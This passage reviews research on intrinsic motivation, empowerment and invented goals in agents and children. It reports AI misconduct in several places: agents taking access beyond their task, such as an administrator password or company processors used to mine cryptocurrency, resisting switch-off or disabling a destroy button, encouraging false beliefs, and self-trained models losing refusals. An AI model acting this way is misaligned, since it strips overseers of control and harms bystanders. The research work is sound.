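That explanation works less well for the three small models in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026), which had already learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Before self-training, they refused 96–99% of harmful requests on a separate test. After 500 steps, they refused about 70–75%, whether they had trained with Absolute Zero or with EVOL-RL, a method that uses self-generated maths problems.

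Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which learns to use a desktop computer and sets itself harder tasks based on its recent failures. After training, its rate of completing unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. It had also become better at ordinary computer tasks, so some of the rise may have come from finishing more of what it started. But it also stopped avoiding phishing websites and carried out harmful instructions, which the original agent had refused.

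### Finding the cause

Shao and colleagues checked whether the reward for difficulty might itself be harmful, perhaps by drawing the model towards strange or dangerous exercises. They found only ordinary coding problems, with nothing explicitly unsafe in the exercises or solutions.

Another possibility is that any further training weakens earlier safety training. To test the effect of the training method, Shao and colleagues took the exercises that the smaller coding model had solved correctly and trained the original model to imitate the solutions. Its HarmBench score fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with a fall to 63.5% under self-play. So the training method matters a great deal, but the test can't show whether it matters who wrote the exercises, because the model wrote them in both cases.

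Chae and colleagues' measurements fit the idea of wear. Imitating solutions changed the most parameters, self-play changed fewer, and reinforcement learning on human-made problems changed the fewest. Safety seems to decline in the same order. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning on human-made maths and coding problems kept safety steady or improved it on five sets of harmful requests. These results come from studies that used different models and tests, so the pattern is only suggestive.

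Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of when safety should survive. They treat each answer as following one of several patterns, each with a fixed chance of being correct and a fixed chance of being safe. Training changes how often the model uses a pattern:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(chance of being correct / β)

Here β sets the penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose two patterns are equally common. One is always correct but safe only 80% of the time, while the other is never correct but always safe. With β at 0.5, training raises the correct pattern's share from 50% to 88%, which lowers overall safety from 90% to 82%. If both patterns were equally safe, training would not change overall safety.

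Training a model with a reward for coding can change how it answers harmful requests, because it uses many of the same parameters for both. The theory implies that this should not happen, since answers to harmful requests earn no coding reward. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists greater vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) among the risks of such training. It adds that the costs of this training are neither inevitable nor unique to it.

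The subject of the exercises may also matter. A model that earns reward for code and never for refusing could easily learn to answer every programming request with a program. That would explain why refusals nearly disappeared on RedCode-Gen. It can't be the full explanation, since refusals also fell in the models trained on maths.

Four training runs from the same starting model would help to separate these explanations:

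| Run | Exercises | Training for the proposer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Self-written code | Yes |
| B | Self-written code | No |
| C | Human-written code, equally difficult | None needed |
| D | Human-written maths, equally difficult | None needed |

If safety falls further in A than in B, the proposer's training is the likely cause. If A and B fall equally and C falls less, something about self-written exercises adds to the damage. If A, B and C fall together but D does not, the cause is probably the focus on code. If all four fall together, further training is enough to explain the damage. The runs would need to use the same learning algorithm, number of steps and penalty for drifting, and each would need several repeats. The starting model should already refuse harmful requests reliably, and the harmful tasks should be separate from the practice tasks, as they are for the household agents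 in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026).

A rough version would take little work because both models needed are public. Absolute Zero's smaller base model and SimpleRL-Zoo, which trained on human-made maths problems, both started from Qwen2.5-7B. Running the same safety tests on the two would suggest whether self-play did more damage than training on human-made problems, although any difference could also arise because one trained on code and the other on maths.

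Difficulty and learning progress on coding exercises do not measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests, so people have to specify what training should preserve. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) uses self-play itself for safety training. Liu, Fu and Ho identify the features most responsible for refusals, less than 2% of those measured, and penalise changes to them during self-training. Shao and colleagues tried to restore safety after self-training by training the smaller base model on 1,000 examples of safer and less safe answers. Its HarmBench score rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%.

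## Empowerment and the pursuit of control

Empowerment measures how much an agent could do from its current state, so unlike learning progress, it doesn't fade as the agent masters a skill. Someone who holds the keys to a building has this kind of control whether or not she ever opens a door. Empowerment worries alignment researchers because an agent that maximises its own control may end up taking control from people. Some of them have proposed that the agent instead increase the control of the people near it.

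### Control measured in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005. According to *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025), the idea came from work on how intelligence might emerge in very simple organisms, which have to coordinate their actions with what they sense.

Imagine that an agent can send messages only by acting. A friend sees what happens afterwards and tries to work out which action the agent took. Empowerment is the largest amount of information the agent could get across in this way, which engineers call the channel capacity:

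empowerment(*s*) = max over *p*(*a*) of Σ *p*(*a*) *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) log₂ [ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) / *p*(*s*′ | *s*) ]

The sum runs over all actions *a* and next states *s*′. The term *p*(*a*) is how often the agent takes action *a*, and *p*(*s*′ | *s*) is how often *s*′ follows *s*, averaged over those actions. "Max" means the largest value the sum can take across all possible mixtures of actions.

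Suppose the agent stands where four corridors meet:

| Situation | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Each corridor leads to a different room | 2 bits |
| Two of the corridors lead to the same room | 1.58 bits |
| The agent reaches the room it chose 70% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time | 0.64 bits |
| Every corridor leads to a random room | 0 bits |
| The agent is in a dead end | 0 bits |

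When nothing is random, the answer is simply the logarithm of the number of different outcomes, so four rooms give log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Noise lowers the figure because the friend can no longer be sure which corridor the agent chose. In the 70% case the remaining uncertainty is

0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 3 × 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 1.36 bits,

which leaves 2 − 1.36 = 0.64.

Yiu and colleagues compare a light switch with a dimmer. The dimmer offers more control because it has more settings. If turning it set the brightness at random, it would offer less control than the switch, despite producing more variety.

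Empowerment also handles the noisy television better than prediction error does. The button that jumps to one of eight random channels offers only about 0.72 bits of empowerment, because the agent controls only whether the channel changes. A remote control with eight numbered buttons offers 3 bits. An agent that maximized empowerment would prefer the numbered remote, but would have no reason to keep pressing its buttons once it had it.

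An agent's empowerment can depend on how many steps ahead it is measured. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes two agents locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key. Over a single step the key may make no difference, but over several steps its owner can reach far more places. Designers therefore often measure empowerment over sequences of actions. The computation required grows quickly with the length of the sequence, since an agent with ten possible actions has ten billion different sequences of ten steps.

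### Do people seek control?

In the 1970s Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to the feet of three-month-olds, so that kicking made the mobile move. Yiu and colleagues recount that infants in experiments like this kept going after they had largely stopped looking at the effect, only glancing quickly to check that it still worked. In another experiment, infants smiled and cooed when their own movements produced the effect, but not when it happened regardless of what they did. This is close to what White meant by effectance. A 2023 study found that infants alternated between kicking and lying still, which reduces the mobile's movement but makes their influence over it clearer. However, they may have been seeking information rather than control, because keeping still is also a good way to find out whether kicking matters.

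Yiu and colleagues tested older children and adults with three machines that turned a star into another star. The fixed machine always made stars of the same size. The graded machine made a big, medium or small star to match the slot the original went into. The random machine also made all three sizes, but the choice of slot had no effect on the size. By the formula, the graded machine offers log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of empowerment, and the other two offer none.

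The researchers asked 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults which machine they would keep if they had to work to make new things. Forty-nine percent of the children and 75% of the adults chose the graded machine. When the question was which machine to keep for play, 31% of the children and 59% of the adults chose it, and the children's choices split almost evenly across the three machines.

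The question about work gives people a practical reason to want control, because a predictable machine is more useful for making things to order. The question about play comes closer to testing whether people like control for its own sake, and most adults still chose the graded machine. The children showed no preference for it, perhaps because a surprising toy is more fun.

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) studied people who were already playing *Little Alchemy 2* for pleasure. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements two at a time to make new ones. Fire and earth make lava, for example, and clay and life make a human. The game has 720 elements, but only about 1.3% of the possible combinations produce anything. The researchers analysed 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 players.

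The researchers measured an element's empowerment by counting the new elements it could lead to. "Human" leads to 83, while "alien" leads only to a UFO. This count captures the same idea of opening up options as channel capacity, though it isn't one. Players can't see the game's full list of recipes, so the researchers trained neural networks on part of the list and the meanings of the words to estimate which combinations would look promising. They then compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried. Both empowerment (a coefficient of 0.38) and a preference for seldom-used elements (0.22) helped predict the choice. Players were also more likely to continue after making an empowering element.

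A player who only wants combinations to work could produce much of this pattern, because failed combinations provide no empowerment. To check, Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures. Empowerment still predicted what people chose, but its coefficient was only 0.08. Habit had a far stronger influence. Players tended to reuse elements they had just used, partly because elements stayed in the play area after a failed attempt.

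The researchers also made two small versions of the game with identical recipes, one with the original names and pictures and one with scrambled pictures and nonsense names such as "Vode" and "Flut". Empowerment predicted choices in the meaningful version (0.30) but not in the scrambled one (−0.05). People evidently need to know something about the world before they can tell which steps will open up more of it.

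It's still unclear whether the players enjoyed having options. The obvious aim of *Little Alchemy 2* is to fill the inventory, and making a human early is an excellent subgoal for that. Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that players may also set themselves specific goals. Someone trying to make a solar cell would take a different route from someone trying to make chicken soup.

### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

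*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* compares people and trained agents in Crafter, a simple game in the style of *Minecraft*. Aly Lidayan and colleagues let 24 adults and 26 children aged eight or older play for up to 20 minutes, without a score or a stated objective. Players could discover how to make a pickaxe from wood and use it to mine coal. Children took over 1,300 actions on average, and adults took over 2,700.

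The researchers trained three kinds of agent for a million steps each. One earned reward for visiting a wide range of states, another for gaining information, and the last for the game's achievements, such as making a pickaxe. They didn't train an agent on empowerment because calculating it at that scale takes too much compute.

Adults explored further than the entropy and information-gain agents on all of the study's five measures, and further than the children on four. The information-gain agents did about as well as the children, except that they covered less of the map. The people had a large advantage because they already knew what trees and axes are for, though the agents had far more time.

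Lidayan and colleagues then calculated how much state entropy, information gain and empowerment each person's play had produced. Entropy and empowerment tracked achievements in both adults and children. In the 2025 preprint, they reported that information gain did not track human exploration. In the version published in November 2026, with the same number of players, they reported that it did in adults, but not reliably in children. They estimated information gain from how often a player had tried each action in each situation, so it is closer to a count of novelty than a measure of changing beliefs. A player can raise it by trying useless actions everywhere, and they suspect that the children did more of this.

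These correlations don't show what the players were trying to do. The empowerment calculation used only what each player had experienced, and treated untried actions as offering little control. A player who makes a pickaxe discovers more things she can do, so her empowerment tends to rise along with her achievements, even if all she wanted was a pickaxe. The agents' scores did not reliably indicate their objectives either. Agents trained on information gain ended up with more empowerment than the children, although their reward did not include it, and agents trained on entropy reached less entropy than either of the other trained kinds.

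The children's self-talk may be a better clue to their aims. Among the ten who talked enough to analyse, those who more often voiced goals such as "I need meat!" earned more achievements per game (*r* = 0.80). With ten children this result is only suggestive, and children who were doing well may have had more goals to talk about.

An experiment could test whether people value control for its own sake by offering players two routes to the same prize, one of which also opens up options they know they will never get to use. Players who want control only as a means to an end would have no preference between the routes.

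### Control as an end and as a means

A designer can include empowerment in an agent's reward, so that the agent is rewarded for having control regardless of how it uses that control. An agent without this reward may still seek control as a subgoal, because control helps with almost any task.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved mathematical results that, as Yang and colleagues put it, suggest that most reward functions favour keeping future choices open. For example, suppose a designer puts a prize in one of four rooms, and an agent can either take a corridor to one room or enter a hall that leads to the other three. If every room is equally likely to hold the prize, the hall is the right choice three times out of four, even though the agent gets nothing for entering halls. By the same reasoning, agents with very different tasks have a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown.

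Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that this account is incomplete, because an agent could also seek power out of an intrinsic drive to keep its options open. Given two regions with the same immediate reward, an agent with that drive would choose the one that offered more control. This is certainly true of an agent whose designer rewards empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi also argue that it holds for AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and needs far too much computation to run. Their proof is less convincing here, because it shows that a learning version of AIXI eliminates the difference between an estimate of empowerment and its true value, but a more accurate estimate doesn't by itself lead the agent to choose regions with more control.

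What a designer can do about an agent's pursuit of control depends on why the agent pursues it. Suppose an agent is repairing a program and could obtain the server's administrator password. Its current access lets it bring about 4 different outcomes, and the password would raise that to 1,024, increasing its empowerment from 2 bits to 10. An agent rewarded for empowerment therefore gains from having the password even after the repair is done. Deleting the empowerment term from its reward would remove this incentive. An agent rewarded only for the repair has no such term to delete, but it still has an incentive to take the password if the password makes success more likely. In that case, the designer has to restrict the agent's access or penalize it for taking the password.

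Both agents have a reason to resist being switched off. A switched-off agent can't repair anything, and since it can't affect what happens next, its empowerment is 0 bits.

### Why a curious agent might want more computing power

Learning progress seems a much safer reward than empowerment, because it rewards an agent for getting better rather than for gaining control. But an agent can learn only about what it can sense, act on and remember. Csaky (2026) argues in *Artificial Agency Program* that an agent rewarded for learning progress should therefore try to relax whichever of these limits most restricts its future learning, as long as doing so is worth it.

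Suppose an agent's surroundings yield 1 point of learning progress now and 10% less at each later step. If it discounts the future by 0.95 per step, it can expect a total of

1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9 points.

Suppose a better camera would reveal enough new patterns to double this to 13.8 points, but getting it takes five steps in which the agent learns nothing. The camera is still worth 0.95⁵ × 13.8 ≈ 10.7 points today, which is more than 6.9, so the agent should get it. The same would be true if getting it took up to 13 steps. Once the agent has learned most of what the camera can show it, it may have the same reason to get more memory or a faster processor. Fading rewards stop an agent from practising one skill for ever, but here they also lead it to seek upgrades.

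This applies only to agents that plan for future learning progress. Gaven and colleagues' MAGELLAN picks among existing goals according to recent progress, so it wouldn't spend five steps on a camera if it learned nothing during those steps.

Csaky's proposed reward subtracts the costs of observing, acting, computing and storing information. In the example, adding the camera would lower the agent's reward if it cost more than about 3.8 points. But if the agent can use someone else's processors for free, the formula doesn't discourage it from using more unless the designer adds a charge. Csaky presents the pressure to expand as a hypothesis and proposes experiments to test it. He doesn't treat it mainly as a danger, because he thinks of people and their AI tools as one system whose abilities should grow together.

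According to *Goals Without Authors*, by the AI safety organisation LawZero, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported in December 2025 that one of their AI agents had used company processors to mine cryptocurrency, a task nobody had assigned. LawZero regards this as an example of "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. The case is important because it happened outside a safety test. LawZero's account doesn't establish why the agent did it and mentions no reward for curiosity or empowerment, so leaving such rewards out of an agent's training may not be enough to stop it from acquiring resources.

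### Helping one person at another's expense

If an agent can estimate its own empowerment, it can also estimate a person's. An assistant that maximises its user's empowerment is attractive because it doesn't need to know what she wants. For example, clearing boxes from a hallway helps her wherever she is going. Researchers have been developing assistants of this kind since at least 2020, mostly in settings with one assistant and one user.

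Yang and colleagues added a bystander. They measured "effective empowerment", which is the information that a person's actual actions carry about what happens next, without searching for the best possible mixture of actions. They then defined

bystander disempowerment = *J*(reference assistant) − *J*(trained assistant)

where *J* is the bystander's effective empowerment summed over an episode, with later steps counting for less. A positive result means that the bystander has less influence with the trained assistant than with the reference assistant, which acts at random.

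The experiments took place on a grid of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walked to a goal, scored a point and received a new goal elsewhere. The assistant worked only for the user. In half of the experiments it maximised the user's empowerment, and in the other half it tried to infer her goal and help her reach it. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities:

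| What the assistant can do | Layouts with disempowerment: empowering the user | Layouts with disempowerment: inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants never earned reward for harming the bystander. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander boxed into a corner because freeing it would have done nothing for the user. The goal-inferring assistant often froze the bystander. Yang and colleagues think it did this because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's route. The empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, since it already modelled the bystander's movements as random.

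The percentages count any drop in the bystander's influence, so they don't measure how much the bystander lost. At a rate of 50%, the assistant could have helped the bystander just as often. The comparison with a random assistant is also a little odd, because a random assistant moves boxes into people's way too. In the last row it can freeze the bystander, which may make the trained assistant look better. Still, the gap between 27% and 96% is too large to dismiss, and it comes from the assistant's objective, since its abilities were the same.

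Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when disempowerment must occur. Suppose a trained assistant takes actions that favour the user over the bystander five more times than the reference assistant would, after discounting. If each action reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.4 bits, the total loss is at least 2 bits. If the bystander gains no more than 1 bit from everything else the assistant does, the bystander ends up worse off. The theorem mostly just adds up gains and losses, but it shows that disempowerment depends on how often the assistant takes such actions, not just on whether the layout allows them.

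Yang and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, on 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that empowered only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the number of goals the user reached. The researchers point out that nobody knows the correct weights for the two people, and that an assistant in a crowd would need to know what every bystander can do.

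### A fairer measure of human power

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) replace channel capacity with a measure of how many goals a person can reach. They object that channel capacity doesn't measure what people can achieve, account for their mistakes, or provide a way to combine the power of several people.

For each possible goal *g*, they calculate *C*(*g*), the probability that the person would reach it if she wanted to, reduced for delay. Her individual power is

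*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ

with ζ greater than 1, so that a few reliable options count for more than many unreliable ones. If she can reach any of *k* goals for certain, her power is log₂ *k* bits, the same as her empowerment. The two measures differ when people make mistakes. Suppose she picks the item she wants from a menu with probability

*e*³ / (*e*³ + *k* − 1)

where *k* is the number of items. She then chooses correctly about 53% of the time from a menu of 19, but only 17% of the time from a menu of 100. With ζ = 2, the shorter menu gives her 2.4 bits of power and the longer one 1.5. Channel capacity would rate the longer menu much higher, at 6.6 bits against 4.2, because it assumes she can always pick what she wants.

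To combine people's power, Heitzig and Potham use

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the measure protects those with the least power. Suppose a user and a bystander have 3 bits each, and the assistant could raise the user to 5 bits by lowering the bystander to 1. The sum of their power would stay at 6, so the joint objective in Yang and colleagues' experiment would be indifferent. With ξ = 1, *P* falls from 2 to about 0.9, and the assistant leaves the bystander alone. Further formulas combine *P* over time and over uncertain futures, again giving extra weight to the worst cases.

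Heitzig and Potham derive the formulas from a list of conditions. One requires that adding a goal the person can't reach doesn't change her power. Another requires that shifting power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, as long as the stronger one doesn't become the weaker. With ξ = 3, taking away one person's last choice between two certain outcomes outweighs giving seven other people unlimited power, if they too began with two options each. Heitzig and Potham admit that this may look extreme, but defend it on the grounds that everyone has some minimal rights. A reader who thinks large benefits to many people can justify a small loss to one will want a much smaller ξ, which the conditions allow, since they only require ξ to be positive.

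The agent that Heitzig and Potham describe would ask people to confirm irreversible orders, because people sometimes give orders by mistake. In one example, where each step has a 10% chance of error, it asks for confirmation once and then obeys. It would also make binding promises about its behaviour so that people could plan around them. These predictions come from small mathematical models and informal arguments, and Heitzig and Potham leave experiments to later work.

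They also expect the agent to disable a button that would destroy it, since destruction would permanently deprive people of its help, but usually to leave a pause button working. Heitzig and Potham reply that the agent protects itself only when this increases human power by its own measure, so the behaviour may not be undesirable. That reply depends on the measure being right. People are most likely to want to destroy the agent when they believe it has gone wrong. If the fault is in its model of their power, it will use that same model to decide whether to let them.

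Deception raises a similar difficulty. If false beliefs about one another would make people cooperate better, the agent might encourage those beliefs, since cooperation would help people reach more of their goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising differences between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the agent predicts. This could work, but the agent's honesty would then come from the penalty, not from its concern for human power.

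People might also come to depend on the agent so heavily that they could do little without it. The proposed solution is to make the agent plan as though it had a small chance of turning into one that acts at random or even tries to reduce human power. It then has a reason to help people keep abilities that they could use without it, or against it. A related problem is that the agent may gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. The formulas count only human power, so this would count as a problem only if it reduced what people could do.

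An agent repairing a program would probably behave better with this measure than with novelty. It would have a strong reason not to delete the project, because doing so would leave its user unable to produce any of the versions she might want. But if two repairs left her with the same options, the measure would give the agent no reason to do one first, even if she urgently needed it. Heitzig and Potham suggest giving more weight to the goals she is likely to have. The agent would then have to guess what she wants, and the main appeal of empowerment was that it avoided such guesses.

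## Play and invented goals

Gareth Wild set himself the goal of parking in every space in one supermarket's car park. It is hard to see which intrinsic motivation signal could have suggested this goal. He already knew how to park, he had little to learn from the last few spaces, and finishing the set gave him no new control. Novelty comes closest, because a space he had never used would score higher than one he had. But novelty can only rank parking spaces once someone has chosen to count them rather than something else, such as trolleys.

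Children often invent goals, such as going down the slide backwards, crossing the dining room without touching the floor, or hopping home on one foot. Any theory in which people choose goals by following a single signal has to explain where such goals come from. The experiments on learning progress and novelty could not address that question, because the researchers supplied the activities.

### Needless effort

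People usually take the easiest route to what they want, and even infants expect others to do so. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) tested whether young children recruited at a museum in the United States stop doing this when they play.

In the first experiment, 24 children aged three to six saw three stories, each about two characters with the same errand. In one story, both had to fetch a key from a box, and one ran straight to it while the other hopped around on the way. The experimenter explained that one character was playing and asked which. Fourteen children picked the inefficient character every time, nine did so in two stories out of three, and one never did. A child who pointed at the livelier character would have given the same answers, so this is weak evidence about what children think play is.

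The second experiment tested what children do themselves. Thirty-eight four- and five-year-olds fetched an item from each of two rooms. In one room, a box of stickers stood at the centre of a spiral of dots and tape on the carpet. In the other, a cup of pencils stood on a low desk and more pencils hung on the wall, some so high that a child had to jump for them. The experimenter said she needed the item from one room and asked for help. For the other room, she said she had paperwork to do and suggested a game of getting the item.

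In the third experiment, the children searched instead of fetching, and they themselves benefited from the task. For example, they needed a ball to roll down a ramp, and it was equally likely to be in a single drawer on one side of the room or in one of twelve drawers on the other. Checking the single drawer first is sensible, because one look shows which side the ball is on. Afterwards the experimenter proposed hide-and-seek and asked where the child wanted to play. Another version used a toy with two buttons and a toy with eight. Chu and Schulz ran the experiment twice, with 40 four- and five-year-olds each time.

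The table gives the number of four- and five-year-olds who chose the costlier option:

| | On an errand | In play |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers: taking a detour | 0 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Pencils: taking one from the wall | 7 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Search, first run: starting with the larger set | 9 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Search, second run: starting with the larger set | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

The difference for pencils is not statistically significant on its own, and 24 out of 40 is not clearly more than half. But the direction is the same in every row. About three quarters of the children in the search experiment also correctly said that the smaller set would be easier, so most of them knew which option was harder.

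Once they had chosen the harder way, the children went about it efficiently. All 13 who took a pencil from the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who took a detour to the stickers kept to the spiral. Several added difficulties of their own. Six children went round the spiral twice, and one walked it backwards. Another went round five times, at one point putting the stickers back in the box to do another lap.

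Chu and Schulz also tested 29 three-year-olds on the search task. The children favoured the larger set both on the errand (59%) and in play (76%), and only 12 could say which set was easier. Chu and Schulz suggest that the children may not have grasped the difference in effort, and that three-year-olds may be readier to treat any request as a game.

Chu and Schulz conclude that neither outside rewards nor the usual intrinsic ones, such as rewards for learning, adequately explain this behaviour. The drawer choices are weak evidence for that conclusion, because information gain predicts both of them. On the errand, looking in the single drawer yields 1 bit about where the ball is, while looking in one of the twelve yields only about 0.25 bits. In hide-and-seek, the ball is presumably in whichever set the child picks. If the child picks the single drawer, the ball can only be there, so looking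 yields no information, while the first look among the twelve yields about 0.41 bits.

The spiral is harder to explain this way, since a child learns nothing new about the stickers from a fifth lap. Novelty or the wish to practise might explain a lap or two, but the researchers measured neither. It also mattered that nobody was waiting for the stickers in the play condition, so a detour had little downside for the child.

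Most of these children were also choosing a goal rather than inventing one. The researchers had laid the spiral and hung the pencils so that choices that took extra effort would be easy to spot. The child who walked backwards did invent something, as did one who used a pencil from the wall to swat at another.

### What foolish goals might be for

Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2024), in *In praise of folly*, argue that even foolish or unachievable goals are valuable because they contain structure that helps people think and plan. For example, a child might want to cross the dining room without touching the floor. This goal gives her a way to test ideas, whereas almost any idea would be acceptable if she had only asked herself what she could do in the room. Chairs now matter because they will bear her weight, and the gap by the door is a problem. She might think of standing on one chair while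 pushing another ahead of her, a plan she would never need if she could walk across the room. Chu and colleagues add that other people can take up such plans without sharing the original motive and adapt them over generations.

*Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism* (Chu, 2023), a doctoral thesis on how flexibly people think, offers some support. In its experiments, adults and children endorsed speculative ideas mainly according to how well the ideas would answer the question at hand, even when the ideas were implausible and had no evidence behind them. People can therefore use a question to sort ideas before they have evidence, and they could plausibly use a goal to sort plans in the same way.

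In their 2023 paper, Chu and Schulz suggest that the reward of play may be tied to thinking rather than learning. They reason that someone who explores only where she expects to gain information will miss whatever she didn't know to look for, and that changing the usual costs and rewards makes her explore in ways her existing habits would not suggest. They call these ideas speculative. They also predict, but have not tested, that children would run faster down a hallway for thirty made-up "balloop points" than for a part that a toy needs.

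Such play may still be learning, with benefits that come much later. Monkeys that balance on unstable branches may be building skills they will need later, and a child who keeps inventing problems gets practice at solving them. Chu and Schulz partly agree, suggesting that needless effort might serve learning in the long run. The two views are compatible if one explains what motivates the child and the other explains why the tendency survived. But the long-run view is much too flexible to predict what a child will do next, because almost any behaviour might help her eventually. The theory has to specify which ability should improve and when.

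An experiment could offer children pairs of games that need equal planning, where they can learn something from only one game in each pair, such as how an unfamiliar toy works. If learning is the reward, children should prefer that game. If planning is rewarding in itself, they should like both about equally. They should also prefer a game that needs a lot of planning to one that needs little when there is nothing left to learn from either.

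A longer study could have some children make up their own rules for throwing and climbing while others practise the same movements efficiently for the same number of hours. If the first group became better at throwing and climbing than the second, that would support the learning view. If they were no better at either but found more original solutions to an unrelated problem, that would support Chu and colleagues. A defender of the learning view could still say that the first group had learned to solve problems, but the dispute would then be mostly about words.

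### A goal written as a program

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, studied invention more directly. They propose that a goal can be represented as a small program that takes a record of what someone did and returns a score. To collect examples, they had adults explore a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture, then make up a single-player game with a scoring system. Of the 114 people who finished, 98 supplied a usable game. Most of the others broke the rules, submitted duplicates or left the game unclear.

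The researchers translated each game by hand into a formal language. A program in this language states what the player has to do and how to score it, and may also describe how to set up the room and when the game ends. An earlier paper, *Creativity, Compositionality, and Common Sense in Human Goal Generation* (Davidson, Gureckis and Lake, 2022), prints the code for one participant's game. The player throws a dodgeball into a bin, earns a point for each success and loses a point for every five throws. In plainer notation it runs:

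```
HIT = these three things, in order:
    the player holds a dodgeball
    the ball moves while the player isn't holding it
    the ball lies still in the bin

THROW = these three things, in order:
    the player holds a dodgeball
    the ball moves while the player isn't holding it
    the ball lies still, anywhere

score = number of HITs − (number of THROWs / 5)
```

Someone who throws ten times and gets four balls in the bin scores 4 − 10/5 = 2 points. Scoring depends on the order of events, because a snapshot of a ball in the bin doesn't show whether the player threw it or put it there. A check of only the current state, like the one in Little-Zoo, could not express this game.

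The program also has a loophole that lets a player stand over the bin and drop the ball in, getting a HIT and a THROW each time, worth 0.8 points. Most people who heard the rules would call that cheating, but the code allows it, and an agent trained to maximise the score would be rewarded for it. Another participant's game closes the loophole by requiring the player to be a metre from the bin.

The 98 games mix familiar and odd elements. The researchers broke the programs into small building blocks, such as "an object moves while nobody holds it", and found 126 different ones. The five most common made up almost half of all uses, while 63 appeared only once. People threw balls and stacked blocks. A few also threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls. One game added two unusual conditions to a standard throwing game. The player had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping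 off the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

The researchers checked their translations by running the programs on recordings of people playing. Fifty-six of the 98 participants met every condition of their own game at some point, and 86 met at least one. The others may have missed their shots or lost interest, or the translation may be wrong.

The researchers paid adults to invent a game with a score, so the results provide little evidence about when people invent goals unprompted. The researchers also acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to write a goal such as doing well in school as a program.

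### Generating new games

To invent games automatically, Davidson and colleagues needed a way to judge candidates and a way to search for them. The judge is a weighted sum

*f*(*g*) = θ · φ(*g*)

where φ(*g*) is a list of 89 measurements of the game *g* and θ holds their weights. One measurement is whether the game uses every object it defines. Another is how many of its conditions somebody in the recordings had actually met, which helps to weed out physically impossible games.

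The weights come from comparing each human game with 1,024 damaged copies, in which a random piece of the program has been replaced by another random piece. Training reduces

loss = −ln [ exp *f*(real) / (exp *f*(real) + Σ exp *f*(damaged)) ]

If the real game and all its copies had the same score, the loss would be ln 1,025, or about 6.9. The loss approaches zero as the real game's score rises above those of the copies. The score *f* therefore measures how much a program resembles a game that a person would make up.

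The search fills a grid of 2,000 slots, each reserved for a different kind of game, such as one with two throwing parts, a stacking part and no set-up. At each step it takes a game from the grid and changes it at random or splices it with another. The new game goes into the matching slot if that slot is empty or holds a lower-scoring game. Without the slots, the search could easily end up with 2,000 versions of the same high-scoring game. The search starts from random programs, so the human examples influence it mainly through the judge.

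One hundred people then rated three kinds of game on five-point scales: 30 human games, 30 generated games from the same slots, and 30 generated games from slots that no human game occupied. GPT-4 wrote all the descriptions, so the wording did not reveal which games were human.

| Average rating | Human games | Generated, same slots | Generated, new slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
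| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

The first two columns do not differ significantly on any measure. The actions that satisfied a human game and its generated counterpart usually overlapped little, so the generated games were not just copies. However, the raters hardly agreed with one another (0.15 for human-likeness and 0.12 for fun, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so a modest difference could have gone undetected.

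The games from new slots did clearly worse on most measures, even though the researchers had left out the ten with the lowest scores. The games' parts often made sense separately but not together. One game combined throwing golf balls with placing blocks, for no apparent reason. The method works well for games similar to human examples but less well for games unlike them, which is a serious limitation for open-ended learning.

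Games that the judge scored higher also tended to be rated as less creative and less difficult. The top-scoring games were mostly simple ball-throwing games. An agent that chose its goals only for human-likeness might keep throwing balls into bins.

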